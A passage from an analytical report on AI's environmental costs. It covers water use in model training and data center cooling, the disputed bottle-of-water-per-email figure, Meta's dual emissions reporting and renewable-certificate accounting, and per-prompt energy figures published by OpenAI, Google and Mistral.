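Undocumented derivatives may be far more numerous, since Hugging Face hosts over two million models, datasets and applications. But without records, nobody knows whether they add 1% or 100% to the base. That is a good reason to collect the data, but not to assume that the total is large. Raza and colleagues also suggest that reporting could cut redundant computing by 15% to 50%, because people would check whether a suitable derivative already existed. They offer no measurements to support this, and searching existing model pages might save much of the same computing.

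They also respond to the objection that reporting would burden small developers and lead to false figures. The system would accept rough estimates and mark which values were measured, and a developer could fill in the form in under five minutes. That seems reasonable for a four-hour fine-tune, but a rough voluntary estimate would be much harder to justify for a derivative that takes hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours.

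## The water used by GPT-3 and Olmo 3

The best-known estimate is that training GPT-3 consumed about 5.4 million litres of water. Developing the whole Olmo 3 family consumed about 15.9 million litres. Generating electricity used 87% of the water for GPT-3 and almost all of it for Olmo 3, so cooling the computers used little. The GPT-3 work also led, through a newspaper article, to the claim that a chatbot uses a bottle of water to write one email. That figure was almost certainly far too high, but news outlets were still repeating it in October 2026.

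### How data centers get rid of heat

Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes three linked loops that carry this heat out of a typical large data center. In the first loop, air or liquid picks up heat from the servers. A second loop of chilled water absorbs heat from the first, and a third releases it outdoors. The third loop usually determines how much water the site consumes.

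Many sites release the heat through a cooling tower, which sprays warm water into moving air. Some of the water evaporates and carries the heat away. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so operators must regularly drain some of it. A dry cooler instead blows outside air over sealed pipes, like a car's radiator, and evaporates no water. In cool climates, operators can also blow filtered outside air straight through the building, though some spray water into that air on hot days.

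The term "closed loop" can be misleading because the loop that cools the servers may be sealed while a tower outside evaporates water. Filling the sealed loops takes little water. Masanet estimates that the chilled-water loop of a 100-megawatt data center takes 0.5 to 1.5 million litres to fill, about what three to eight American homes use indoors in a year.

Data center operators evaporate water to cool servers because it saves electricity. In a presentation to Vermont's legislature, *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers* (Ren, 2026), Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, cited Amazon's figure that evaporative cooling at its Louisiana sites cuts electricity demand by 25% to 35% when the grid's summer load is highest. Jonathan Koomey, who has studied data centers for over 25 years, told Deseret News (2026) that avoiding water on site can even increase total water use,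 because generating the extra electricity also takes water.

Avoiding evaporation on site saves water overall only if power plants consume less water than that to generate the additional electricity needed. At the American average of 3.14 litres consumed per kilowatt-hour, avoiding a litre of evaporation must therefore take less than about 0.32 kilowatt-hours of additional electricity. At 1.29 litres per kilowatt-hour, the rate in the Olmo 3 count, the limit is 0.78 kilowatt-hours.

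Newer AI hardware may ease this trade-off because it tolerates warmer coolant. Masanet calculates that if the liquid entering the servers can be 45 °C, a dry cooler works without a chiller until the outside air reaches about 40 °C. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) estimates that China's AI data centers would consume about 192 billion litres of water in 2028 if they all relied on evaporative cooling.

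### Water withdrawn and water consumed

Withdrawal is all the water a user takes from a river, lake or aquifer, and consumption is the part that doesn't return, mostly because it evaporates. The difference is greatest at power plants that pass river water through once and put it back. On average, generating a kilowatt-hour of electricity in the US withdraws about 44 litres of water and consumes about 3.

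Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, projected that AI worldwide would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027, about half of what the United Kingdom withdraws in a year, and consume 0.38 to 0.60 billion. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) gives the withdrawal range as AI's "water footprint". Reading that range as water lost overstates the projected loss by a factor of 11.

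### The GPT-3 calculation

Li and colleagues, who include Ren, estimated consumption with this formula:

*Water = server energy × on-site WUE + server energy × PUE × off-site factor*

The off-site factor is the water that power generation consumes per kilowatt-hour. For GPT-3, they started from the 1,287 MWh that Patterson and colleagues had calculated:

*On site: 1,287 MWh × 0.55 L/kWh = 0.708 million litres*

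*Off site: 1,287 MWh × 1.17 × 3.142 L/kWh = 4.731 million litres*

The location of the training run is not public, so Li and colleagues had to guess the other inputs, using Microsoft's average WUE for its US data centers and the average US off-site factor. With Microsoft's average WUE for Asia, 1.65 litres per kilowatt-hour, the on-site water would be 2.1 million litres. With 3.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, an outside estimate for an average data center, it would be 4.9 million litres, seven times the published number. Li and colleagues also left out experiments and failed runs.

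The calculation counts some of the electricity twice. The 1,287 MWh already includes a PUE of 1.10, and Li and colleagues multiplied it by a second PUE of 1.17. Without the double counting, the total falls to about 4.7 million litres, a small correction compared with the uncertainty about the site.

Counting the water that evaporates from hydropower reservoirs makes a bigger difference. The first version of the paper, from April 2023, put the total at 3.5 million litres because its off-site factor of 1.8 excluded this water. The later factor of 3.142 includes it. The first version lists 68 litres per kilowatt-hour for hydropower, compared with 2.3 for nuclear, 1.7 for coal and 1.1 for gas.

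Researchers disagree about how much reservoir evaporation to count. According to Masanet, assigning all of it to electricity gives 84 litres per kilowatt-hour in the United States. Subtracting what would have evaporated before the dam existed, and dividing the rest equally among uses such as irrigation and flood control, gives 4.32 litres. The lower figure is easier to defend, because a reservoir with several purposes would lose most of that water whether or not a data center bought the power. Choices like this explain much of the 24-fold spread Masanet found in possible estimates for American data centers.

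### The Olmo 3 calculation

Morrison and colleagues trained Olmo 3 in a Texas data center that uses closed-loop cooling without evaporation, so they set its on-site WUE to zero and multiplied the total electricity used by 1.29 litres per kilowatt-hour. A kilolitre (kL) is 1,000 litres.

| Part of the project | Calculation | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1,947 MWh × 1.29 | 2,512 kL |
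| Development | 8,305 MWh × 1.29 | 10,714 kL |
| Data generation | 2,032 MWh × 1.29 | 2,621 kL |
| Making the hardware | 13.2 million GPU-hours × 0.003 L | 40 kL |
| Total | | 15,887 kL |

Morrison and colleagues say the total equals the water an average American uses in 140 years. They criticise the GPT-3 estimate for speculating about location and energy use. This criticism is fair about the location but less so about the energy figure, which is based mostly on OpenAI's own data.

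Their own count has weak points too. They attribute the 1.29-litre figure to the data center and its power company in one place and to a 2020 guide from the World Resources Institute in another. As with carbon, they applied the Texas factors to the Frontier supercomputer, so they assumed that its cooling used no water either.

Olmo 3's final runs used 51% more electricity than GPT-3's training but less than half as much water. Exchanging the factors shows why:

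| | With the GPT-3 factors | With the Olmo 3 factors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 training, without double counting | 4.7 million L | 1.7 million L |
| Olmo 3 final runs | 7.0 million L | 2.5 million L |

So the gap comes from the assumed cooling and power supply, not from the models. The Kansas Department of Commerce's *DC Mythbuster* (2026) gives an industry average WUE of 1.9 litres per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, cooling would have added about 19 million litres to the Olmo 3 total, more than doubling it. Morrison and colleagues therefore want rules on water to address cooling systems and power plants rather than AI workloads. That is sensible, though developers can also affect water use by choosing where to rent computers.

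Estimates for larger models vary just as much. According to Smart Water Magazine, the United Nations University report *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training GPT-4 took about 600 million litres of water and 50 to 70 GWh of electricity. That is 9 to 12 litres per kilowatt-hour. At Olmo 3's rate, the same electricity would have consumed 65 to 90 million litres.

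### The bottle of water

The 2023 paper also estimated that ChatGPT consumed 500 ml of water for a conversation of roughly 20 to 50 questions and answers. Li and colleagues assumed about 4 watt-hours per answer, and later changed the range to 10 to 50 medium-length responses. Their US averages give about 17 ml per response, of which 2.2 ml is for cooling.

In September 2024, the Washington Post published *A Bottle of Water Per Email* (Verma and Tan), for which Ren newly estimated that GPT-4 used 519 ml of water to write a 100-word email. The water per kilowatt-hour had hardly changed from the earlier estimate, but the assumed energy had risen 35-fold, to 140 watt-hours.

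Ren did not publish the calculation behind the 140 watt-hours. In *I might have found the specific way*, Andy Masley, a writer who thinks critics exaggerate AI's water use, tried to reconstruct it from a podcast interview. He thinks Ren started with about 5 watt-hours for an email from Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, and multiplied by 26 because GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion. But leaked details suggest that GPT-4 used only about 280 billion parameters at a time, which would make the multiplier 4. Masley adds that the Llama measurements came from a test setup far less efficient than a commercial service. He concludes that the estimate was 54 to 270 times too high.

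That range is unreliable because Masley multiplies several uncertain corrections that may overlap. A simpler check from the same article is more convincing. A server of the kind that ran GPT-4 drew about 10 kilowatts, so using 140 watt-hours to write one short email would take the whole server about 50 seconds, but in practice such servers answer many users at once.

Ren told Deseret News in June 2026 that a two-year-old number cannot describe today's systems and that no single figure fits all of AI. Masley cited newer estimates of 1 to 10 ml per prompt, including water used for power generation. *Expert Assessment* (2025) points out that Google's figure of 0.26 ml for a typical Gemini prompt covers only on-site cooling.

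Marketplace's *A simple AI query uses a bottle of water* (October 2026) still repeats the old claim that a 100-word email takes about a bottle. It credits the finding to the Riverside researchers and links to the GPT-3 paper, which contains no such figure. The full headline adds that the water is "just to keep the servers cool", but even at 140 watt-hours, cooling at Microsoft's average rate would take only about 77 ml. The article later explains that power plants use water too.

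### A factor of 1,000 in "Empire of AI"

Karen Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI* contained a larger error. According to WIRED (2025), Hao wrote that a data center Google had proposed in Cerrillos, Chile, could need over a thousand times as much water as the local population used. The comparison relied on a government document that labelled residential use in litres when the figures were in cubic metres. Masley questioned the comparison, and Hao (2025) confirmed the mistake and published a correction.

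In the new text, Hao says that the data center could use more water than all 88,000 residents. Google's application allowed for 169 litres a second, or 5.33 billion litres a year, while residents used 5.10 billion litres in 2019, a ratio of 1.045. Masley, in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, puts the ratio at about 0.22. Hao's figure assumes that Google draws the maximum all year. Hao defends using it because nobody knows how much to reduce it by and because companies can later ask for more. It is a fair upper limit but a poor guide to a normal year, since a data center needs its maximum only on the hottest days.

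Hao also corrected "consume" to "use" in a sentence about AI's worldwide water use in 2027, because the figure was Li and colleagues' projection of water withdrawal.

### Small totals and local shortages

Training these models uses little water compared with farming. A 100-acre walnut farm uses about 284 million litres a year, according to figures from Deseret News. At that rate, GPT-3's training used as much water as two acres of walnut trees use in a year, and the whole Olmo 3 project used less than six acres' worth.

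The national totals are small too. American data centers used about 64 billion litres on site in 2023, three times as much as in 2014, according to CalMatters' *Is Sam Altman right that almonds use more water than ChatGPT queries?* (2026). Masley, quoted by Willison (2025), says they account for about 0.2% of the country's freshwater consumption. His daily total is four to five times the on-site figure, so it presumably includes water used by power plants. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says that 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as growing one almond. Experts told CalMatters that nobody could verify this from public data.

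Data centers mostly use treated drinking water from local utilities, which must be able to meet demand on the hottest day of the year. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that data centers evaporate about 75% of the water they withdraw, compared with 12% for other users of public supplies. A proposed data center in Newton County, Georgia, asked for about 23 million litres a day, and a representative of the water authority replied that "we just don't have the water". According to *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree*, the American West and Southwest have about 20% of the country's servers but 70% of the industry's water footprint when each litre is weighted by local scarcity.

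A yearly total can hide high water demand on peak days. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) describes a Microsoft site in Wisconsin that is expected to use an average of about 87,000 litres a day, roughly the indoor use of 170 homes. Microsoft requested 2.6 million litres for the site's peak day, enough for about 5,000 homes.

To judge whether a site's water use is harmful, a community would need to know how much the site withdraws on its peak day and how much spare capacity the utility has that day. It would also need to know the site's yearly consumption, the source of the water and how scarce water is in that basin. Han and colleagues want operators to report peak use, which they rarely do now. Many large operators don't even publish yearly totals for individual sites. For a training run, the developer would also have to report the location and dates, because a cooling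 tower evaporates much more water in summer. By Li and colleagues' formula, a tower's water use roughly doubles as the wet-bulb temperature, which combines heat and humidity, rises from 4 °C to 21 °C.

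## Why Meta's Llama models emitted thousands of tonnes or none

Meta published two figures for the emissions from training its Llama 3.1 language models in 2024: 11,390 tonnes of CO2e and zero. Both follow the accepted rules. The first is location-based, and the second is market-based, so it credits Meta for clean power it had paid for. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also report their emissions both ways, and their market-based figures for electricity are about a fifth of the location-based ones. The organisation that writes the rules has been trying to tighten them since 2022, and most companies that responded to its proposal opposed it.

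### The two figures on the model card

A model card is the documentation a developer publishes with a model. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a copy of the card in Microsoft's model catalogue, lists three models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters:

| Model | GPU-hours | Location-based | Market-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million | 420 t | 0 t |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million | 2,040 t | 0 t |
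| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 8,930 t | 0 t |
| Total | 39.3 million | 11,390 t | 0 t |

Meta used Nvidia H100 GPUs with a rated power of 700 watts, which is enough to reconstruct the first total:

*39.3 million GPU-hours × 0.7 kW = 27,510 MWh*

*11,390 tonnes ÷ 27,510 MWh = 0.414 kg per kWh*

The 0.414 kg includes the data center's overhead as well as the grid's emissions, since Meta describes the power figure in the model card as adjusted for power usage efficiency (PUE). The average American grid figure of 0.385 kg and a PUE of about 1.08 would give almost the same number, so Meta probably used similar values.

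This method likely overstates the chips' power use by assuming their rated power, but it omits the rest of each server and the network, so the two errors partly cancel out. Using the 600 watts per chip and the overhead factor of 1.74 from the Olmo 3 study raises the total to about 17,000 tonnes. Making the hardware would add about 500 tonnes at that study's rate. The card also counts only the GPU time "required for training each model", which seems to exclude experiments and failed runs. Nobody outside Meta knows how much computing those took, but if they took only as much as the final runs, they would double the total.

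The card for Llama 3.3, a later 70-billion-parameter model, lists the same 39.3 million GPU-hours and 11,390 tonnes, as Willison (2024) noted when it came out. Adding up Meta's cards would therefore count the same emissions twice. For Llama 4, released in 2025, Meta reported 7.38 million GPU-hours, with location-based emissions of 1,999 tonnes and market-based emissions of zero again, according to ConductAtlas' *Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Energy Disclosure*. Nearly all of the 82% drop in location-based emissions from Llama 3.1 comes from using fewer GPU-hours. It is unclear whether Meta has published comparable figures for its later models.

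### How the zero arises

NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 70B*, another copy of the card, includes Meta's explanation that the company has matched 100% of its electricity use with renewable energy since 2020, and "therefore" the market-based emissions from training were zero. The matching claim covers the whole company over a whole year, so Meta did not have to show that any wind or solar farm was running while Llama trained.

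The matching relies on certificates. When a wind or solar farm generates a megawatt-hour, a registry issues a certificate that lets its owner count one megawatt-hour of electricity as clean. A company can buy certificates without the electricity, which goes to someone else. These are called unbundled certificates, and they often come from a farm that has been running for years. A company can also sign a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract for a farm's output that usually includes the certificates. Many companies sign before the farm is built. At the end of the year, the company compares its certificates with its electricity use. If it has enough certificates from the markets where it uses electricity, each of which can be as large as the United States, it can report market-based emissions close to zero.

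Suppose a developer uses 100 MWh to train a model overnight, when gas plants supply much of the local grid's power and each kilowatt-hour emits 0.4 kg. The developer has bought certificates for 100 MWh that a solar farm generated at noon. Under annual matching, it reports zero emissions. If it had to match each hour separately, it would report 40 tonnes, because the farm generated nothing at night. The location-based figure would usually use the grid's yearly average. If that average were 0.35 kg per kilowatt-hour, the figure would be 35 tonnes.

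None of these three figures measures how much the developer changed total emissions. That also depends on what the solar purchase changed at noon:

| What the purchase changed at noon | Emissions avoided | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, since the farm would have run anyway | 0 t | 40 t |
| It added a farm to a grid already full of solar power (0.1 kg/kWh avoided) | 10 t | 30 t |
| It added a farm that replaced gas power (0.4 kg/kWh avoided) | 40 t | 0 t |

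The reported zero is accurate only in the last case. Solar power is also a poor match for data centers because they run around the clock. A solar farm that generates for eight hours a day can cover at most a third of a data center's steady demand hour by hour, however many certificates it produces.

Google reports that it bought enough renewable power to match 100% of its annual electricity use in 2025. But when matched hour by hour on the same grid, about 65% of its electricity was carbon-free (Cruz, 2026, *How AI quietly rewrote Big Tech's climate promises*). The share was as low as 13% in Asia-Pacific, which S&P Global (2026) attributes partly to a shortage of land for solar and wind farms in places such as Singapore and Taiwan.

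### What each method rewards and hides

The main argument for market-based accounting is that it rewards companies for paying for clean power. If two companies have identical data centers in Texas and only one finances a new wind farm, their location-based emissions are the same. A company could lower that figure by using less electricity or moving to a cleaner grid, but not by financing the wind farm. Supporters also say that the market-based method describes what a company buys, so the wind farm doesn't need a physical link to the data center.

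Critics of the market-based method include Ressel of the Kairos Fellowship, a campaign group, who told Computer Weekly that Google's figures use clean energy bought elsewhere "to obscure real emissions". Google also publishes the higher, location-based figures, but the public tends to see the lower ones. Google's estimate of emissions per Gemini prompt is also market-based.

Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) gives an extreme example of the gap between the two methods. In the year to June 2025, Microsoft's electricity use in North America caused 6.27 million tonnes of emissions by the location-based method and 1,232 tonnes by the market-based one. The two totals can also move in opposite directions. From fiscal 2020 to fiscal 2024, Microsoft's location-based emissions from purchased energy more than doubled worldwide, while its market-based emissions fell by 43%.

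Two companies can also claim the same clean power. A company that buys no certificates normally uses the grid average, which includes wind power that another company has already claimed. Using a residual mix, the carbon intensity of the electricity nobody has claimed, avoids this. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on Google notes that comprehensive residual mix factors exist only for Europe, which may lead to double counting elsewhere.

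The location-based figure is the better starting point for judging a training run, because it at least reflects the power stations on the grid that supplied the run. The market-based figure is a useful record of what a company bought, but it is misleading when published alone. Meta deserves some credit for putting both on its model cards.

### Whether the purchases add clean power

The best argument for market-based accounting depends on the purchases leading to new wind and solar farms. The companies' own reports contain only indirect evidence that they do, and that evidence is weaker for certificates than for long-term contracts.

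Microsoft stopped using short-term unbundled certificates in February 2025 and left them out of its accounts for the whole fiscal year. Its market-based Scope 2 emissions, those from purchased energy, rose from 0.26 to 2.71 million tonnes. Its electricity use grew by 24% and its location-based emissions by 21%, so most of the tenfold increase came from leaving out the certificates. These figures do not show whether the certificates had ever helped to add new generating capacity. Changemakr's *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap* calls them "non-additional", meaning that they paid for power that would have existed anyway. That is plausible, since a cheap certificate from an old wind farm is unlikely to lead anyone to build a new one. S&P Global (2026) expects Microsoft's move to help develop new capacity, because the company now gives priority to investing in new power.

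A long-term contract has a more believable effect, because a developer can show it to a bank before construction begins. In November 2026, Amazon announced four solar and wind farms in India with a combined capacity of about 2 gigawatts. Clancy (2026), in *Behind Amazon's new carbon-intensity pledge*, credits them to $4 billion of power purchase agreements. Amazon has contracts with more than 700 projects, totaling over 40 gigawatts. But a list of projects doesn't show how many would have gone ahead with another buyer, and where solar power is already the cheapest option, many might have. The accounting rules don't require a company to show that a project depended on its contract, so a megawatt-hour from a decades-old dam can lower its market-based emissions as much as one from a new solar farm.

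### The attempt to require hourly matching

The rules come from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, whose standards most large companies use to report emissions. Its Scope 2 guidance dates from 2015 and requires both methods. It asks companies to match certificates to their consumption "as close as possible" in time, and in practice they match by the year. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) describes the main changes it proposed to the market-based method in October 2025:

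- Large organisations would have to match their purchases to their consumption hour by hour. Smaller ones could continue with annual matching.
- The clean power would have to come from a place that could plausibly deliver it to the buyer.
- For electricity that a company has not matched, it could no longer fall back on the grid average. It would use a residual mix or, if none existed, a fossil-fuel factor.
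- Existing long-term contracts could remain eligible under a legacy clause, and the new rules would come in gradually.

Under these rules, the developer in the example could not use its noon solar power to offset its night-time computing. But the legacy clause could delay much of their effect for years for a company like Amazon, which has hundreds of existing contracts.

The consultation drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. According to One Stop ESG's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision* (2026), 70% of the 909 respondents who gave a view on hourly matching offered little or no support, and only 12% of companies supported it. Companies, industry groups and consultants made up 62% of all respondents, so the 70% figure mostly reflects the views of organisations that would have to follow the rules or advise on them. Reporting programmes and data providers were more supportive. Campaign groups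 and academics were split on hourly matching but favoured the delivery requirement more.

Opponents of hourly matching worry that costs, audits and missing data would discourage companies from buying clean power at all, leaving the grid dirtier. Supporters answer that it already works in a growing number of markets, and that it would direct money to clean power when and where it is scarce. Both sides are predicting how buyers would behave. Some buyers might give up, but this is less likely for the largest technology companies, which already employ specialists to buy their power. Some respondents wanted to go further and allow claims only on newer projects, which would address the problem of old dams and wind farms more directly.

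The big cloud companies disagree about tougher reporting rules. Amazon joined Apple and Schneider Electric in a letter warning that such rules would slow companies' shift to clean energy, according to Decarbon's *Apple, Amazon, Schneider Electric warn GHG Protocol that tougher Scope 2 reporting*. In 2025, however, Google began using certificates that record the hour of generation, a practice that Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* describes as in line with the proposed rule. In November 2026, *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) set out Google's plans to expand its use of these certificates. Microsoft's and Meta's positions are less clear. Microsoft has given up its weakest certificates, but that is separate from hourly matching. Meta's public goal is explicitly to match its annual use.

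In July 2026 the Protocol's standards board left the proposal undecided and asked its technical group to work on several market-based approaches that reflect differing views on how companies can best clean up the grid. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) reported that month that a second consultation would follow later in the year and the new standard in 2027. Some companies may have to publish hourly figures anyway. *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026) reports that the Science Based Targets initiative, which approves corporate climate targets, will require major energy users to disclose how closely their electricity matches renewable generation hour by hour.

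### Company totals under both methods

The choice of method matters much more for whole companies than for single models. Meta's Scope 2 emissions for 2024 were 5.97 million tonnes by the location-based method and 1,358 tonnes by the market-based method, according to its *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* (2025). Llama 3.1's 11,390 tonnes equal about 0.2% of the location-based total.

Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* on Amazon and its report on Google both give market-based and location-based Scope 2 figures for 2025. *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026) reports Meta's totals for all scopes. The figures below are in millions of tonnes. The location-based totals for Amazon, Google and Microsoft are calculated by replacing the market-based Scope 2 figure with the location-based one.

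| Company and year | Scope 2, location-based | Scope 2, market-based | All scopes, location-based | All scopes, with contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2025 | 21.82 | 3.74 | 98.9 | 80.8 |
| Google, 2025 | 15.15 | 2.82 | 31.2 | 18.8 |
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | 12.03 | 2.71 | 30.4 | 21.1 |
| Meta, 2024 | 5.97 | 0.001 | 15.6 | 8.2 |
| Meta, 2025 | | | 21.7 | 11.9 |

Contracts and certificates reduce the combined Scope 2 emissions of Amazon, Google and Microsoft from 49 million tonnes to about 9 million. These totals cover everything the companies do, including Amazon's deliveries, and don't list AI separately.

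Contracts also lower Meta's Scope 3 emissions. According to Meta's *Environmental Data Index* (2025), contracts took 7.4 million tonnes off its 2024 total, but only 6.0 million of that was in Scope 2. Some of the rest may be from electricity at rented sites, which companies can count as Scope 3.

A company can match all its electricity with renewable power and still report market-based emissions, as Google did in 2025. Google adds up its purchases worldwide and counts the renewable power already in local grids, but Scope 2 certificates have to come from the market where the company uses the electricity. In North America, contracts reduced Google's emissions from 11.67 to 0.78 million tonnes. In Asia-Pacific, contracts reduced emissions only from 2.25 to 1.88 million tonnes, so that region accounts for two thirds of the company's market-based total.

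Under the market-based method, reported emissions can also fall while electricity use grows. Google's electricity use rose by 37% in 2025, yet its reported operational emissions fell by 2%, according to ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals "Getting Harder"*.

### How the companies reworded their pledges

Even with contracts included, all four companies' emissions are far above their starting levels. Amazon's total has risen by 58% since 2019 and Microsoft's by 62% since fiscal 2020. Google's emissions have risen by 81% since 2019, by its own measure. Meta's net total has more than doubled since 2020. Much of the recent growth comes from buildings and hardware, which electricity certificates do not cover. At Microsoft, emissions from capital goods such as servers and data centers rose by 44% in one year.

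The companies have kept their main targets but changed much of the language around them. In 2023, Google stopped claiming that its operations were carbon neutral. Cruz, whose firm sells services for energy-efficient software, counted how often certain terms appear in Google's yearly reports. The phrase "net-zero goal" appears five times in the 2024 report and not at all in the next two, while "moonshot" goes from about four uses to about twenty. A word count is weak evidence on its own, and Google still says it aims for net zero by 2030. But it has introduced an "ambition-based" emissions total that leaves out about 4.4 million tonnes included in its standard one.

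In 2020, Microsoft promised to be carbon negative by 2030, meaning it would remove more carbon than it emits. In *Our 2025 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2025), the company called this "a marathon, not a sprint" and gave the rise in emissions since 2020. Cruz points out that the text of the 2026 report gives only the 25% rise over the previous year, so readers have to work out the comparison with 2020 from the data tables.

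Amazon has matched its yearly electricity use with renewable energy since 2023, two years ahead of its target, but its reported emissions from purchased electricity still rose by 34% in 2025, according to Trellis' *Amazon stays stubborn on net zero pledge*. In November 2026 Amazon adopted a new measure, with a goal of cutting emissions per megawatt-hour by 65% between 2019 and 2030. Thomas Day of the NewClimate Institute, a research group that has criticised Amazon's pledges before, objected that this does not commit the company to lower emissions overall. For example, if Amazon's electricity use tripled over that period, it could meet the goal exactly while its emissions from electricity rose by 5%.

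In its *2025 Sustainability Report* (2025), Meta promised to keep matching 100% of "our electricity use" with clean energy. On its website, Meta now uses the more accurate phrase "our annual electricity use" and describes its long-term goals as "big bets". On November 19, 2026, Meta went further than the other three by announcing that it was reconsidering the 2030 date for net zero. Its executives blamed the speed of AI's expansion and delays in connecting clean power to the grid, and gave no date for a decision.

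## Energy per prompt as reported by OpenAI, Google and Mistral

For two years, the usual figure for a chatbot's electricity use was 3 watt-hours (Wh) per ChatGPT query, ten times as much as a web search. In 2025, OpenAI and Google published figures about a tenth as high, 0.34 Wh and 0.24 Wh, and Mistral AI published the emissions and water use of a single response. Google's and Mistral's per-prompt figures leave out training, and OpenAI did not say what its figure covers. The figures are also for ordinary chat, and a task given to an AI agent can use hundreds of times as much electricity.

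### Where the 3 watt-hours came from

The claim that a prompt uses ten times as much energy as a web search goes back to *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (de Vries, 2023), a commentary that reached its estimate in two ways. One started with a remark by the chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that an exchange with a language model probably costs ten times as much as a keyword search. De Vries multiplied Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 Wh per search by ten. This calculation assumes that the ratio of costs is also the ratio of energy, and applies it to a figure that was already 14 years old.

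The other calculation used an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that ChatGPT needed 3,617 Nvidia servers to answer 195 million requests a day:

*3,617 servers × 6.5 kW × 24 hours = 564 MWh a day*

*564 MWh ÷ 195 million requests = 2.9 Wh per request*

The 6.5 kilowatts is the server's power at full load, so de Vries wrote "at most" 2.9 Wh. The popular version of the claim leaves out "at most".

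In February 2025, Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* redid the estimate for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model. It assumed an answer of 500 tokens and a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter:

*2 × 100 billion × 500 = 10¹⁴ operations*

*10¹⁴ ÷ (989 trillion per second × 10% utilisation) = about 1 second on an H100*

*1 second × 1,500 W × 70% = 1,050 joules, or about 0.3 Wh*

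The 1,500 watts include the chip's share of the power used by the server and the building, and the 70% allows for chips that run below full power. According to Epoch AI, the tenfold gap is mainly due to the assumed length of the answer. SemiAnalysis had assumed 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, while answers in a large collection of real chats averaged fewer than 300 tokens. Epoch AI also assumed a more efficient chip and a smaller model. Its estimate was still partly guesswork, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4o's size, and other reasonable assumptions gave results from 0.1 to 4 Wh. Long inputs also raise the figure, to about 2.5 Wh for a 10,000-token document and almost 40 Wh for 100,000 tokens.

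OpenAI's *Environmental Impact of AI*, a page for teachers and students, dismisses the claim of 3 Wh per prompt as speculative and outdated. It cites Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 Wh instead of a measurement by OpenAI.

### What the three companies published

| | OpenAI, June 2025 | Mistral, July 2025 | Google, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Average ChatGPT query | 400-token answer from Le Chat | Median Gemini text prompt |
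| Electricity | 0.34 Wh | Not published | 0.24 Wh |
| Emissions | Not published | 1.14 g CO2e | 0.03 g CO2e |
| Water | 0.32 mL | 45 mL | 0.26 mL |
| Training | Not stated | Only in a separate total | Left out |
| Making the hardware | Not stated | Included | Included in emissions |
| Carbon accounting | None | Location-based | Market-based |
| Outside reviewers | None | Resilio and Hubblo | None named |

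OpenAI's figure of 0.34 Wh per query comes from a single sentence in an essay by Sam Altman, which Willison (2025) quotes. Altman gave no method, did not define a query, and did not say whether the average covers images, reasoning models, idle machines or cooling. In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Mytton welcomed having a number to compare with estimates but noted that much was missing.

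Altman's water figure works out to 0.95 litres per kilowatt-hour, well below the American average of about 3 litres for power generation alone, so it probably covers only cooling at the data center. His energy figure is plausible because it is close to Epoch AI's, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it.

### Google's count of idle machines and overhead

Google published its method in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The company used power readings from the machines that served Gemini in May 2025, added up the energy over a day or more, and divided the total by the number of prompts. The energy total includes the smaller models that sort and rank prompts, but not training, data storage, users' devices or networks outside the data center.

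| Part of the system | Energy per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Active accelerators | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| Processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 Wh | 8% |
| Total | 0.24 Wh | |

Google also estimated energy per prompt the way many earlier benchmarks had, counting only the active accelerators in the most efficient tenth of its data centers. The result was 0.10 Wh, which Google Cloud calls "an optimistic scenario at best". The full figure is 2.4 times as high. Including the other equipment raises the estimate by a factor of about 1.7, and including the less efficient sites raises it by a further factor of 1.4.

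The count should include idle machines because Google keeps spare capacity ready for surges and breakdowns. These machines use a small share of the electricity because the service is busy. In a test of BLOOM with much less traffic, idling used about three quarters of the electricity.

Google's reported median is the average energy per prompt for one Gemini model. Elsworth and colleagues calculated this average for each model, ranked the models by it, and reported the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. If 60% of prompts went to a small model averaging 0.2 Wh and 40% to a large one averaging 2 Wh, this method would report 0.2 Wh, while the average over all prompts would be 0.92 Wh. Google argues that a few very demanding prompts distort an average, which is a good reason to use the median to describe typical use. But multiplying the median by Gemini's traffic would not give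 the total energy use, which is what the climate impact depends on.

Google also reported that the energy used by its median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, mostly because of better models. That implies about 8 Wh in May 2024, well above the 3 Wh figure that people now treat as debunked. Some of the fall may have occurred because a lighter model now handles the median prompt.

### The critics and Google's reply

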